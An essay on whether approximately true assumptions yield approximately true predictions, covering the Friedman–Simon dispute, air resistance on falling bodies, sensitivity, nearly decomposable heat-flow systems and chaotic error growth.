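# Whether approximately true assumptions yield approximately true predictions

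## Friedman's indifference to assumptions and Simon's reply

The principle of continuity of approximation is the claim that if real conditions come close enough to a theory's assumptions, then what follows from those assumptions is approximately correct. The American social scientist Herbert Simon proposed it in 1962 at a meeting of the American Economic Association, in a short talk published the next year and later known as *Testability and Approximation*. He was answering Milton Friedman, who had argued in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, however false its assumptions. The two men were arguing about business firms and the prices they charge, but the same question arises for other idealized theories. Physicists work out how things fall in a perfect vacuum and economists work out what perfectly informed traders would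 do, though neither group expects to find these in the world. How far anyone can trust the results depends on how close the world comes to the ideal case and how much the remaining difference matters.

Here, an assumption is a statement that a theory starts from, such as that the air pressure is zero or that every seller knows what buyers will pay. A prediction is a statement that follows from the assumptions and can be checked by observation. A prediction can be about the past. Friedman gave the example of a hypothesis which implies that something must have happened in 1906, which historical records can confirm or contradict. An ideal type is a simplified case that a theory describes exactly and that the world can at best approach. Examples are a perfect vacuum and perfect competition, a market in which each seller is so small that a wheat farmer, for instance, would sell nothing if he asked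 a cent above the going price.

### Why Friedman thought realism was the wrong test

Friedman had particular critics in mind. On the standard theory, a firm expands its output until the cost of making one more unit (the marginal cost) equals the revenue from selling it (the marginal revenue), because profit is highest at that point. Starting in the late 1930s, economists such as R. L. Hall and C. J. Hitch in Britain and Richard Lester in the United States studied whether firms really do this and found evidence that cast doubt on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Economics* recounts this history.

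Friedman compared testing economic theories by interviewing businessmen to testing theories of longevity by asking octogenarians how they account for their long lives. He accepted that a businessman may well say that he prices at average cost, just as an expert billiard player may say that he "just figures it out" and then rub a rabbit's foot to make sure. Neither answer helps much in predicting the price or where the ball will go.

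Friedman wrote that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of every trader's eyes and the number of people in his family. Nobody wants such a theory, so a critic who calls an assumption "too unrealistic" needs some way to tell how much unrealism is too much. Leaving out a firm's costs is worse than leaving out its owner's eye colour, presumably because costs make more difference to what the firm does. To learn this, one has to put each factor into the theory and see how much closer the predictions come to actual behaviour; observing that both factors vary is not enough. A critic who ranks assumptions by their realism is therefore already relying on predictions. Friedman concluded that the proper question about assumptions is whether they are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and that only the accuracy of the predictions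 can answer it.

Friedman's position is more careful than the slogan that assumptions don't matter. He considers a theory good enough if no rival predicts better, or if a better rival's extra accuracy isn't worth the extra resources needed to use it. He also judges a theory only by the phenomena it is meant to explain. Economists built the theory of the firm to predict prices and quantities in markets, so it doesn't have to predict what managers tell interviewers. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this aim "narrow predictive success".

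Friedman also offered an explanation of why a false assumption might predict well. Leaves on a tree grow roughly as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as it could, given where its neighbours are. This happens without any intention on their part, because sunlight makes leaves grow and they end up denser where there is more of it. Competition has a similar effect on firms. A firm may run on habit or chance, but if its behaviour happens to match what a profit-maximizer would do, it prospers and expands, and if not, it tends to lose resources. Hence firms behave *as if* they knew their cost and demand curves and had calculated the best course from them.

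Uskali Mäki, a philosopher of economics, notes in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that the wheat-market argument confuses two faults: leaving things out, which every theory must do, and stating something false. No theory can list every trader's eye colour, but that doesn't justify asserting that traders maximize if they don't. Friedman also wrote that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions", which is hard to accept as it stands because, as Mäki observes, it would make a theory in which businessmen try to maximize their losses better still. Paul Hoyningen-Huene defends the sentence by tracing it to Max Weber, the sociologist from whom the notion of an ideal type comes. Read that way, it is mostly a point about abstraction. An important theory explains a great deal from very little, so it has to leave out nearly everything. Friedman's case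 is strongest without the sentence, since he needs only the claim that there is no test of "realistic enough" apart from prediction.

### Simon's three propositions

Simon called Friedman's view the "principle of unreality". The economist Paul Samuelson and the philosopher Ernest Nagel had already attacked its logic at the same symposium, and Simon spent only a sentence on that side of it. He wanted to talk about evidence, and to do so he boiled the theory of the firm down to three propositions:

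- **X:** Businessmen want to make as much profit as possible.
- **Y:** They are able to work out which course of action would achieve this, and they do work it out.
- **Z:** Prices and quantities in the market settle at the levels where the firms' profits are greatest.

X and Y describe the people in the market, and Z describes the market itself. Friedman holds that it doesn't matter if X and Y are false, as long as Z is true.

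Most of Friedman's critics had accepted his view that Z is the proposition economists test, while X and Y cannot be observed because they concern what goes on in businessmen's minds. Simon called this nonsense. If a baker sells 400 loaves a day at the going price, anyone can count the loaves. But to confirm Z, an observer would have to know that 400 is the most profitable number, which requires knowing what the 401st loaf would cost and what every other way of running the bakery would earn. Simon said that no one had observed this in real firms or even proposed a method for doing so. He could not imagine one, since the tester would be as incapable as the firm of finding the optimum. He made the same objection to the survival argument, which he credited to the economist Armen Alchian. The claim that only profit-maximizers survive is no easier to check than Z, because nobody can identify the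 profit-maximizers.

Friedman could reply that he relied on indirect evidence rather than on observing the maximum. He cited "countless applications" of the hypothesis to particular problems and its repeated failure to be contradicted, though he admitted that this record was very hard to document. Simon challenged this evidence in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). He argued that economists have only verified claims weaker than maximization. The best-known is that people generally buy less of a thing when its price rises. But Gary Becker, who was sympathetic to the standard theory, had shown that a wide variety of decision rules, including quite irrational ones, lead to the same result, because a price rise changes what buyers can afford whatever rule they follow. The result is therefore not evidence that people maximize.

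This is a stronger objection to Friedman than Simon's 1963 point about direct observation, which he overstated. An outsider with sales records from hundreds of shops might well estimate the best price more accurately than any one shopkeeper could. The market data Friedman relied on are weak evidence because so many theories fit them.

There was, however, a good deal of evidence about Y, and Simon held that "the vast weight" of it was against the proposition. He said this of Y "at least", since businessmen may well want the profit. His 1963 remarks don't list the evidence. In his Nobel lecture, he added that Friedman's followers would be right to rely on market data alone "if we had no microscopes", but researchers do have them, because they can watch people making decisions, second by second if need be. What they see counts for or against a theory as much as any price series does.

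Simon gave two reasons why the falsity of Y matters even if Z turns out to be roughly true. First, nobody had confirmed Z by observation, so the only ground for believing it was that it followed from true statements about businessmen and true rules for adding their behaviour up into a market. Since Y is false, that ground is gone. Second, economists also use X and Y to derive conclusions they cannot check directly, such as who ends up paying a tax, and governments act on those conclusions. Hausman later made a similar point with used cars in "Why Look Under the Hood?" (1992). Even a buyer who cares only about how a car will drive has reason to have a mechanic look at the engine, because a road test samples only a little of the car's future, and the mechanic's opinion is most useful to someone who plans to drive it somewhere new. This argument seems right, and it works even if one accepts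 Friedman's narrow goal of predicting only market behaviour.

Simon proposed finding true propositions, X′ and Y′, and building a new theory of markets on them. He thought economists had already made considerable progress on this in the two decades before he spoke. Much of that work was his own, and readers need its vocabulary to follow the rest of the dispute.

When outcomes are uncertain, the perfect calculator of proposition Y becomes an expected-utility maximizer, an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average of utility. An option that leads to outcomes *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on is worth *p*₁*u*(*x*₁) + *p*₂*u*(*x*₂) + …, where *u* measures how much the agent values each outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives an example with two gambles. Each either loses €10 or wins €20, but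 the chance of losing is one half in the first and two thirds in the second. For someone who values every euro equally, the first is worth €5 and the second nothing, so the maximizer takes the first.

Bounded rationality is Simon's term for choice by agents with limited knowledge, time and computing capacity. One of his examples was chess, where a player who tried to play perfectly by working through every line would have to evaluate more positions than there are molecules in the universe. Real players therefore use other methods, such as satisficing, which means taking the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best. A driver satisfices by taking the first free parking space within five minutes' walk of the theatre instead of checking every street for the best one.

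### The principle and its condition

None of this forbids idealization, and Friedman's strongest argument still needed an answer. He had argued that if physicists can assume perfect vacuums, economists can assume perfect calculators. Simon was dissatisfied with the other speakers' responses to this. He answered that Galileo studied motion in a vacuum because real conditions sometimes come close enough to one to make the exercise worthwhile, not because the assumption was false. From this Simon drew the general principle that where real conditions "approximate sufficiently well the assumptions of an ideal type", the conclusions derived from those assumptions "will be approximately correct".

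Simon's principle can be stated more precisely using the mathematical definition of continuity, though he did not write it this way. Let *d* be the distance between real conditions and the ideal ones, and *e* the resulting error in the prediction. Then for any tolerance ε greater than zero, there is some δ greater than zero such that *e* is less than ε whenever *d* is less than δ. Simon left open how to measure *d* and how small δ has to be. These are large gaps, because until someone fills them in for the case at hand, a defender of a theory can answer every failed prediction by saying that conditions were not close enough to the ideal. The principle also doesn't hold everywhere. A pencil standing exactly on its point would stay up forever, but one that is off by any amount soon falls.

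Within those limits, the principle permits scientists to idealize and explains why they must. Simon called false premises "a necessary evil". Scientists have too little computing capacity to handle the world as it is, so they simplify, which works when the simplified case is close to the real one. Economists are therefore in much the same position as businessmen. Simon had already argued, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), that a person facing a decision may simplify his picture of the situation until it is small enough to compute with. By 1978 he had turned the parallel into a joke about his colleagues: "They believe that businessmen maximize, but they know that economic theorists satisfice."

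Simon's principle supports the use of idealized assumptions only when real conditions are close to the ideal. Friedman also asked whether assumptions were good enough approximations, but he thought only the success of the predictions could settle it. A feather falls far more slowly through air than the formula for a vacuum gives, and Friedman wrote that "the assumptions are false for a feather because the theory does not work". On Simon's principle, the theory instead does not work because conditions are too far from the ideal, which one can check separately, before making any prediction.

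Friedman has a good rejoinder. Measuring how far conditions are from the ideal doesn't by itself show whether the difference is large or small. We can't tell from the air pressure whether the air is "nearly" a vacuum until we know at what pressures the formula works, and to know that we have to look at predictions. Simon's principle doesn't avoid this problem. But it follows only that successes and failures have to set the scale to begin with. After that, or once a more general theory has been used to calculate the scale, we can use a measurement of the conditions to predict that a theory will fail somewhere nobody has tried it yet. Friedman granted that assumptions are a convenient way of *stating* where a theory holds, but he went too far in denying that anyone can use them to find out where it holds.

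Friedman also kept approximation out of the theory itself. In the model the air pressure is zero, "not 'small'", and all the vagueness is in the rules for applying the model. He thought these rules could never be complete, and that using them took judgement that people learn only by experience. Simon wanted to replace at least part of that judgement with measurement.

The condition is harder to apply to the theory of the firm than to falling bodies, for a reason Mäki brings out. Assuming zero air pressure removes a disturbance, so that gravity, the main cause, acts alone, whereas assuming that businessmen maximize profit asserts the main cause itself. The assumption comparable to the vacuum would be that businessmen have no motive besides profit. Gravity still acts as the theory describes when the air is merely thin, but if businessmen do not calculate, it is unclear what main cause is left.

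An economist could also measure how far businessmen are from maximizing profit in two ways, by how they reach their decisions or by how much profit they miss, and neither is obviously the right measure for a prediction about prices. A baker who sets her price by adding a third to her costs is nowhere near proposition Y, since she has not calculated a maximum or tried to, but her profit could still be within a few dollars of the best possible. Simon's evidence shows a wide gap in how businessmen reach their decisions, but it does not show how much profit they miss.

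Simon's last complaint was about statistics. Statisticians call a deviation from theory "significant" when it is unlikely to have arisen by chance. This test is mostly unhelpful for an ideal type, because everyone already knows that the theory is not exactly true, and with enough data even a trivial deviation will count as significant. If the theory gives a price of $3.00 for a loaf and a million sales average $3.01, a standard test may well reject the theory, even though the difference wouldn't matter to a baker. A scientist needs to know whether the deviation is larger than he is prepared to tolerate. Simon said in 1963 that statistical theory had no place for this second kind of significance, and that until it did, economists would have no proper way to test their extreme hypotheses.

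## Falling bodies in air: how close to true is close enough

Friedman's main example from physics was the law of falling bodies. In a vacuum, a body that starts from rest falls a distance *s* = ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. Air pressure at sea level is about 15 pounds per square inch, and Friedman asked whether that is close enough to zero for the law to apply. It apparently is for a compact ball dropped from a roof, which lands very nearly when the formula predicts. For a feather dropped in the same air, the formula is far off. It is also much less accurate for a ball dropped from an aeroplane at 30,000 feet than for one dropped from a roof, even though the air is thinner at that height.

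Friedman asked whether an air pressure of 15 pounds per square inch is close enough to zero for the formula for falling bodies to work, but he called the question foolish as it stood. The same pressure is 2,160 pounds per square foot, or 0.0075 tons per square inch, and nobody can call these numbers large or small without something to compare them with. The only standard he accepted was whether the formula works. He also denied that the formula assumes a vacuum. In his view, someone who uses it claims only that in many circumstances the air, the shape of the body and the name of the person who drops it make no appreciable difference to how far the body falls in a given time.

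Replying in a footnote to his Nobel lecture, Simon agreed that the simple law is worth using where it is accurate enough. But he wrote that the conditions in which it is accurate are "not at all the conditions under which it is unrealistic", so the example does not support Friedman's praise of unrealistic assumptions. This argument is incomplete. The ball and the feather fall through the same air, so zero pressure is an equally false description of the air around each. Simon needs a sense of "unrealistic" in which the assumption is nearly true for the ball and far from true for the feather.

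### Measuring the distance from a vacuum

Physics supplies one. Suppose that air resistance grows with the square of the speed, which is roughly right for a ball. The ball speeds up until the resistance equals its weight, and after that it falls at a constant speed *v*, its terminal speed. At any lower speed *u*, the resistance is a fraction *u*²/*v*² of the weight, so the ball accelerates at *g*(1 − *u*²/*v*²). Solving this equation for a ball that starts from rest gives the time it takes to fall a distance *s*:

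*t* = (*v*/*g*) · arcosh(exp(*gs*/*v*²))

Here arcosh is the inverse of the hyperbolic cosine, cosh *y* = (e^*y* + e^−*y*)/2. A baseball has a terminal speed of about 42 metres per second. If it falls 20 metres, it takes about 2% longer than it would in a vacuum. If it falls 9,000 metres, it takes about five times as long, treating the air as equally dense all the way down. It lands at about 42 metres per second, whereas the vacuum law gives 420, which is faster than sound.

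The ratio of the time in air to the time in a vacuum depends only on *gs*/*v*². If the ball fell as the vacuum law describes, *gs*/*v*² would be the average air resistance over the distance fallen, as a fraction of the ball's weight. For the 20-metre drop it is 0.11. The table compares this with some other drops, assuming that the feather has a terminal speed of 1 metre per second and that the same equation applies to it.

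| Drop | *gs*/*v*² | Time in a vacuum | Time in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball, 20 m | 0.11 | 2.02 s | 2.06 s |
| Baseball, 9,000 m | 50 | 43 s | 217 s |
| Feather, 20 m | 196 | 2.02 s | 20 s |
| Feather, 1 cm | 0.10 | 0.045 s | 0.046 s |

For its first centimetre the feather falls almost as it would in a vacuum. Air pressure is a poor guide to how closely these falls match a fall in a vacuum, because it is the same in all of them. In Friedman's aeroplane example, the pressure is lower but the error is larger. Between 30,000 and 20,000 feet the air is on average a little under half as dense as at sea level, which raises the baseball's terminal speed to about 63 metres per second. The ball still takes about 53 seconds to fall that far, compared with 25 in a vacuum, because *gs*/*v*² is nearly 8.

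Simon was right about the ball if the assumption is that air resistance is negligible compared with the ball's weight. Anyone can check this before dropping the ball from the roof, for instance by finding how fast air must blow upward to hold it up. Friedman knew that shape and speed mattered as well as pressure, and he mentioned that a more general theory could be used to calculate some of their effects. But he treated them as reasons why an air pressure of 15 pounds per square inch is sometimes "significantly" different from zero. It would have been simpler to measure the departure from the assumption by comparing air resistance with weight.

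### Continuity and sensitivity

With this measure, we can quantify the principle of continuity for falling bodies. Let the distance from the ideal, *d*, be *gs*/*v*², and let the error be the fraction by which the vacuum law gets the time wrong. To keep the error within 5%, *d* can be as large as 0.3, so we can use the law for a baseball that falls up to about 53 metres. Keeping it within 1% means *d* can be no more than about 0.06, which limits the fall to 11 metres.

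Sensitivity is how much a prediction moves for each unit of error in an assumption. When *d* is small, the error in the time is about *d*/6, so the sensitivity is one sixth. This low sensitivity is partly why Friedman's roof example works so well.

Continuity requires only that the error in the prediction shrink to zero as the assumption becomes exact. It doesn't limit the sensitivity. Suppose we assume that a marble is resting on a table when it is really a height *h* above it. The predicted time to land is zero, and the true time is √(2*h*/*g*). The error goes to zero with *h*, so the prediction is continuous. But a gap of one millimetre produces an error of 14 milliseconds, and making the error ten times smaller requires a gap a hundred times smaller. The sensitivity grows without limit as *h* approaches zero. A bound on sensitivity is a stronger condition, which requires a fixed number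 *K* such that the error is never more than *K* times *d*.

Simon claimed only something like continuity. Anyone who relies on his principle will usually also want a bound with a fairly small *K*, because otherwise "sufficiently well" might mean more closely than anyone could arrange or measure.

The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem saw the need for such a condition half a century before Simon. Fletcher (2020), in *The Principle of Stability*, traces it to Duhem's book on the aim of physical theory. A physicist whose thermometer is accurate only to 0.2°C cannot tell 9.99°C from 10.01°C, so a conclusion that follows from a temperature of exactly 10°C is of no use to him by itself. Duhem wrote that someone must also prove that the conclusion "remains approximately exact when the [premise] is only approximately true". Simon stated a general principle, whereas Duhem asked for a proof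 in each case. Duhem's version is safer because it doesn't promise that the proof will succeed, so a single failure would refute Simon's general claim but not Duhem's requirement.

 A single failure would refute Simon's principle as a general claim, but would leave Duhem's demand standing.

Fletcher adds that continuity depends on what counts as similar. Two particles that start to fall at slightly different speeds stay close together over any fixed period if the difference is small enough, but they eventually drift arbitrarily far apart.

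### Empty or false

This bears on an obvious objection to Simon's principle, which applies where conditions approximate the ideal "sufficiently well". If that means well enough to make the prediction approximately correct, the principle is true by definition and so empty. If we can measure closeness separately, the principle has content, but it can be false. In *Realism*, the philosopher of science John Norton makes the related complaint that calling a theory approximately true "tells us nothing about where the theory fails".

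Air pressure illustrates the trouble with judging how nearly true an assumption is without looking at its predictions. For any given object and drop, we can bring the fall as close to the vacuum law as we like by pumping out enough air, so the principle holds. But no single pressure is low enough for every object. To bring the time for a 20-metre drop within 1% of the vacuum time, we have to reduce the pressure to about half of normal for the baseball and about one three-thousandth of normal for the feather. Someone who treated 8 pounds per square inch as "nearly a vacuum" because it works for baseballs would mispredict how long a feather takes to fall.

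Comparing the sizes of forces to decide which to ignore works for falling balls, but it can fail elsewhere. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had a span of 2,800 feet and was only 39 feet wide, a ratio of 72 to 1, compared with 47 to 1 for the Golden Gate Bridge. Laymon (1989), in *Applying Idealized Scientific Theories to Engineering*, describes how the Tacoma bridge's designers allowed for sideways wind forces well beyond those of a hundred-mile-an-hour wind. They ignored the lift from the wind, as engineers generally did, because it was small next to the weight of the bridge and its traffic. But the lift set the flexible roadway twisting back and forth until the bridge was destroyed. A small push can build up a large motion if it keeps coming at the right moments, so the small size of the lift did not show that it could be ignored.

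An assumption can also get closer and closer to the truth, at least on one natural measure, without making the prediction accurate. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, stretches a sphere of radius 1 in one direction into a longer and longer ellipsoid. Around its middle, the ellipsoid comes to resemble an infinite cylinder of radius 1, which has a surface area of 2 for each unit of volume. But the ellipsoid's own ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, so a prediction based on the cylinder stays about 15% too low however long the ellipsoid gets. The ratio for a capsule, which is a cylinder with a half-sphere at each end, does approach 2 as the capsule lengthens.

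Unlike the capsule, the ellipsoid tapers along its whole length. Halfway from the centre to the tip, it is 13% thinner than in the middle, however elongated it is. A defender of Simon could reply that the ellipsoid was never close to a cylinder. That is fair if he had decided beforehand to judge closeness by taper. If he chose taper because the ratio came out wrong, he has gone back to the empty version of the principle.

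Norton uses such cases to distinguish approximations from idealizations, which scientists often confuse. An approximation is an inexact description of the system under study. An idealization is a different system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the one under study. If air resistance is proportional to speed, with a friction coefficient *k*, a falling body of unit mass has speed *gt* − *gkt*²/2 + … , and keeping only the first term gives an approximation. Introducing a second body that falls in a vacuum, at a speed of exactly *gt*, gives an idealization. When Friedman denied that the formula assumes a vacuum, he was treating it as only an approximation.

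Simon's principle is about ideal types, so it applies only if the ideal system exists and has the properties that the nearby cases approach. This condition makes little difference for falling bodies, since a vacuum is a legitimate system and bodies in it behave as the formula describes. In other cases the ideal system may be missing. A growing colony of bacteria follows an exponential law more closely as its numbers rise, because the error from counting fractions of a bacterium matters less. But an infinite colony does not follow the law at all, because it has no finite population to grow.

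### Ways out of the dilemma

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian offer the most promising way out in *Economic Models* (1978). They accept Friedman's point that there is no standard of realism independent of the accuracy of the conclusions, but reply that there can still be a *derived* standard. An economist first decides how accurate he needs the conclusions to be. When he applies the model, he supposes that the assumptions are true to some degree of closeness δ, and that in *any* situation where they were that close to the truth, the conclusions would be accurate enough.

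The words "in any situation" keep this claim from being empty. Suppose someone drops baseballs from various heights and finds that the vacuum law is 5% off when *gs*/*v*² reaches 0.3. A table-tennis ball has a terminal speed of roughly 9 metres per second, so the law should be 5% off after it falls about two and a half metres. He can predict this before dropping one, and he might be wrong. He would have been wrong if he had used air pressure as his measure, since the pressure is the same for both balls. So the dilemma comes down to finding a good measure, one for which the same δ works in all the cases we care about. Gibbard and Varian want such a standard for much the same reason that Hausman's car buyer wants a mechanic, since economists often have to predict the effects of a policy that nobody has tried.

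However, *gs*/*v*² came from a theory of air resistance that is better than the vacuum law. Someone without that theory could have found the measure by experiment, but only by trying many bodies and heights. Where there is no better theory and little opportunity to experiment, the choice of measure is partly a guess.

Laymon offers a test that does not need a number for closeness. If a theory is true, its predictions should become more accurate when scientists apply it to more realistic descriptions, and if they don't, that counts against the theory. His example is the pendulum, which scientists used to measure gravity. They had to correct for the air, and at first allowed only for its buoyancy. In 1832 Francis Baily published the results of swinging pendulums in air at normal pressure and at about a thirtieth of it. For spheres an inch and a half across, he found that the true correction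 was about 1.8 times the one for buoyancy. George Stokes later took the air's viscosity into account as well. His more realistic description narrowed the gap between prediction and measurement, and showed that the correction depends on how widely the pendulum swings, which nobody had noticed.

After Baily's work and before Stokes's, the astronomer George Airy suggested treating the pendulum as if some air stuck to it and added to its inertia but not to its weight. Air does not behave this way, yet Airy's assumption predicted the behaviour of more complicated pendulums about as well as Baily's corrections had done for simple ones. Friedman could fairly cite it as a false assumption that predicts well, even in new cases. But Stokes's account, unlike Airy's, showed that Baily's corrections held only for swings of a particular size.

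One weakness of Laymon's test is that two mistakes can cancel, so that correcting one makes the prediction worse. If a surveyor records the 20-metre roof as 20.7 metres high, the vacuum law gives 2.05 seconds, almost exactly the true time in air, and correcting the height brings back the 2% error. A failure to improve is therefore only provisional evidence against a theory. Laymon also concedes that scientists typically rely on the theory itself to judge which description is more realistic.

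Modellers may also be unable to add realism one piece at a time, as Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) argue in *Deidealization* using examples from economics. The factors a model leaves out may be too many to list, or may depend on one another, so that putting one back changes the parts already there. The modeller then has to build a new model and cannot simply compare the old one with a slightly more accurate version. Air resistance is an unusually easy case because it adds one term to one equation.

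### One assumption, several predictions

Whether an assumption is close enough also depends on what someone wants to predict with it. Brian Weatherson (2004), in *Idealisations in Economics*, uses the example of Boyle's law, under which the pressure of a gas times its volume is roughly constant at a fixed temperature. The standard explanation of the law assumes that the gas molecules never collide. They actually collide all the time, which barely affects the pressure but greatly affects how fast the gas spreads out of an open jar, so nobody could work out which prediction is safe by counting the collisions.

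For the baseball's 20-metre drop, the vacuum law gives a time about 2% too short, a landing speed about 6% too high and an impact energy nearly 12% too high. The departure from the ideal is 0.11 in all three cases, but the errors differ because the sensitivities to it are about one sixth, one half and one, respectively.

Weatherson uses this against a further step in Friedman's argument. Friedman took the maximizing assumption's success elsewhere in economics as indirect evidence that job markets have less racial and religious discrimination where competition is stronger. This would be reasonable if the assumption were literally true, since evidence for it from anywhere would support all its consequences. But if it is a harmless idealization, its success shows only that people's failures to maximize don't matter for what economists have already predicted. Those failures could still matter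 a great deal for discrimination. Weatherson concludes that economists must test each prediction of an idealized model separately.

This is right about Friedman but goes a little too far. Bob McGrew pointed out in a comment on the post that success in one area does carry over if we know why the idealization worked there and the same reason applies in the new case. Collisions between molecules leave the average number of hits on the wall about the same, so ignoring them should be safe for any prediction that depends only on that average. This reasoning doesn't justify ignoring them when predicting how gas spreads. Weatherson agreed that the inference is better when the two predictions are closely related. In the baseball case, the equation for air resistance connects the errors, so someone who knows that the time is 2% off can work out that the landing speed is about 6% off without measuring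 it.

### How much error to tolerate

None of these measures determines how large an error is acceptable. A test of statistical significance doesn't either, as Simon complained. With enough drops, such a test would reject the vacuum law even for the baseball's 20-metre fall.

Estimating the size of the law's error would be more useful. Suppose a student times 400 of these drops by hand, with timing errors of typically a tenth of a second. He could then estimate that the ball takes about 1.4% to 2.3% longer than the law predicts. The law passes if he can tolerate an error of 5%, but fails if he can tolerate only 1%. Statisticians have since developed equivalence tests, in which the researcher chooses a margin beforehand and checks whether the data rule out a larger deviation. These tests largely answer Simon's complaint, although the researcher still has to choose the margin.

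That choice depends on the purpose. Norton remarks that an error of 10% may be a good approximation in one context and a gross mismatch in another. A builder who wants to know how long he has to shout a warning after dropping a hammer can ignore a 2% error. But a student who uses the vacuum law to calculate *g* from the baseball's fall would get 9.46 instead of 9.81, which is too large an error to ignore because it is several times the difference in gravity between the equator and the poles.

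## Errors over time: nearly separate rooms and slightly wrong equations

The vacuum law works for a baseball dropped from a roof but not for one dropped from an aeroplane, because air resistance, which the law leaves out, has more time to slow the ball in the longer fall. How much error a false assumption causes therefore depends on the horizon, the length of time or number of steps that a prediction covers. Simon's principle does not include the horizon.

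In the 1870s, the physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote, in a passage that Fletcher quotes, that the saying "like causes produce like effects" is true only when small differences in the initial circumstances make only small differences to the final state. In his *Essay on Determinism and Free Will* (1873), he called such conditions stable and gave examples of unstable ones, such as a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside and a spark that sets a forest alight. Nobody can predict what happens next in these cases from knowledge that is "only approximate and not accurate". But Maxwell thought that such moments were isolated and made up "no appreciable fraction" of our lives, so people's conduct is still often predictable.

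Duhem's example is harder to dismiss as a rare accident. It came from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who in 1898 worked out how a particle slides without friction on a surface shaped like a bull's head, with horns and ears that stretch to infinity. Some paths stay in a bounded region forever, while others run off to infinity. Hadamard could calculate any path exactly, but he showed that an arbitrarily small change in the starting conditions can turn a path that stays into one that escapes. However good the instruments, a physicist who measures the starting conditions only approximately can therefore never use the calculation to find out whether the particle will stay. Duhem suspected that the same might be true of whether the planets will stay near the sun.

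In this example, a good enough measurement of the particle's initial state would tell the physicist roughly where it goes over any fixed period, but no measurement is good enough to predict its path forever, even roughly.

Maxwell and Duhem were mainly concerned with errors about a system's starting state. A false assumption about how the system works, by contrast, adds to the error at every moment.

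### A building with two wings

Simon had worked on a problem of this kind with the economist Albert Ando before he stated his principle. They studied systems whose parts fall into groups, with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups, and called them nearly decomposable. Simon's example was a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, in which heat passes quickly between the cubicles of a room and slowly between rooms. If the temperatures start out uneven, differences within each room disappear within hours, but differences between rooms can last for days.

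A building with four rooms is enough to show the arithmetic. The two rooms in the east wing start at 30°C and 20°C, and the two in the west wing start at 17°C and 13°C. Rooms in the same wing exchange heat at a rate of 1, which means that a room one degree warmer than its neighbour cools at one degree an hour. Rooms in different wings exchange heat at a rate of 0.01. If *T*₁ is the temperature of the warmest room, *T*₂ that of its neighbour, and *T*₃ and *T*₄ those of the rooms in the west wing, then

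d*T*₁/d*t* = (*T*₂ − *T*₁) + 0.01(*T*₃ − *T*₁) + 0.01(*T*₄ − *T*₁)

We could simplify this by replacing 0.01 with zero, which treats the wings as separate. Or we could ignore the differences inside each wing and follow only the wings' average temperatures, *E* and *W*, with d*E*/d*t* = 0.02(*W* − *E*) and d*W*/d*t* = 0.02(*E* − *W*). The table shows each model's prediction for the warmest room.

| Time | Actual temperature | Separate wings | Wing averages |
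|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30.0°C | 30.0°C | 25.0°C |
| 15 minutes | 28.0°C | 28.0°C | 25.0°C |
| 1 hour | 25.5°C | 25.7°C | 24.8°C |
| 3 hours | 24.4°C | 25.0°C | 24.4°C |
| 24 hours | 21.9°C | 25.0°C | 21.9°C |
| 100 hours | 20.1°C | 25.0°C | 20.1°C |

The first model is accurate at the beginning and badly wrong after a day. The second is five degrees off at the start but almost exact after three hours. Switching from the first to the second after about an hour and a half keeps the error in every room to at most 0.3 of a degree. So a longer horizon does not always make prediction harder, and it can make a cruder model good enough.

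The exact solution shows why this works. The temperature of the warmest room after *t* hours is

*T*₁ = 20 + 5e^(−0.04*t*) + 5e^(−2.02*t*)

The 20 is the average for the whole building, which never changes. The second term is the difference between the wings, and the third is the difference between the two rooms in the east wing, which fades about fifty times faster. By the time much heat has leaked between the wings, each wing has a single temperature.

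In *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) proved a general version of this. As the connections between groups approach zero, the behaviour of the whole system combines that of a set of independent subsystems, one for each group, with that of an aggregate system that has a single variable for each group. At first each group behaves as if it were alone and settles into its own internal balance. It then keeps that balance while the groups slowly adjust to one another.

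The theorem requires weak connections between groups, and each group must also settle quickly into a single pattern. If the east wing had a thick wall between its two rooms, no single average could describe it for the first few days. *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* states this condition as one significant characteristic root for each subsystem, meaning a number that gives how fast a pattern fades or grows. It also notes that P. J. Courtois later worked out the size of the approximation errors for the class of these systems in which the numbers are probabilities of moving between states.

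In the building, if the rate between rooms in different wings is *k*, treating the wings as separate makes the prediction for each room wrong by about 5(1 − e^(−4*kt*)) degrees after *t* hours. The error stays under half a degree as long as *kt* is below about 0.026, which is about 2.6 hours when *k* is 0.01 and 26 hours when it is 0.001. As with *gs*/*v*² for falling bodies, the useful measure of distance from the ideal combines how false the assumption is with how long the error has to grow.

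Simon's principle therefore holds for any fixed horizon, since a small enough leak makes the error as small as we like. But no leak is small enough to keep the error small forever, because even a tiny one eventually brings all four rooms to 20 degrees, while the model with separate wings still predicts 25 in one wing and 15 in the other. Economists sometimes make the same kind of assumption when they study one market as if nothing in it affected the others. That assumption is likewise safer for predicting next month's prices than prices in twenty years.

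### A fish pond with a slightly wrong equation

Heat flow evens out differences, so the error in the building grows slowly and stops at five degrees. In a chaotic system small differences grow exponentially until they are about as large as the system allows. Suppose that an error doubles at each step. An error of 0.001 becomes 0.002 after one step and 1.024 after ten. If the start is exactly right but the equation adds a new error of 0.001 at every step, always in the same direction, the total after ten steps is

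0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1.023

Making the equation a thousand times more accurate keeps its predictions close for only about ten more steps, whereas making the leak in the building ten times smaller kept the predictions close for ten times as long.

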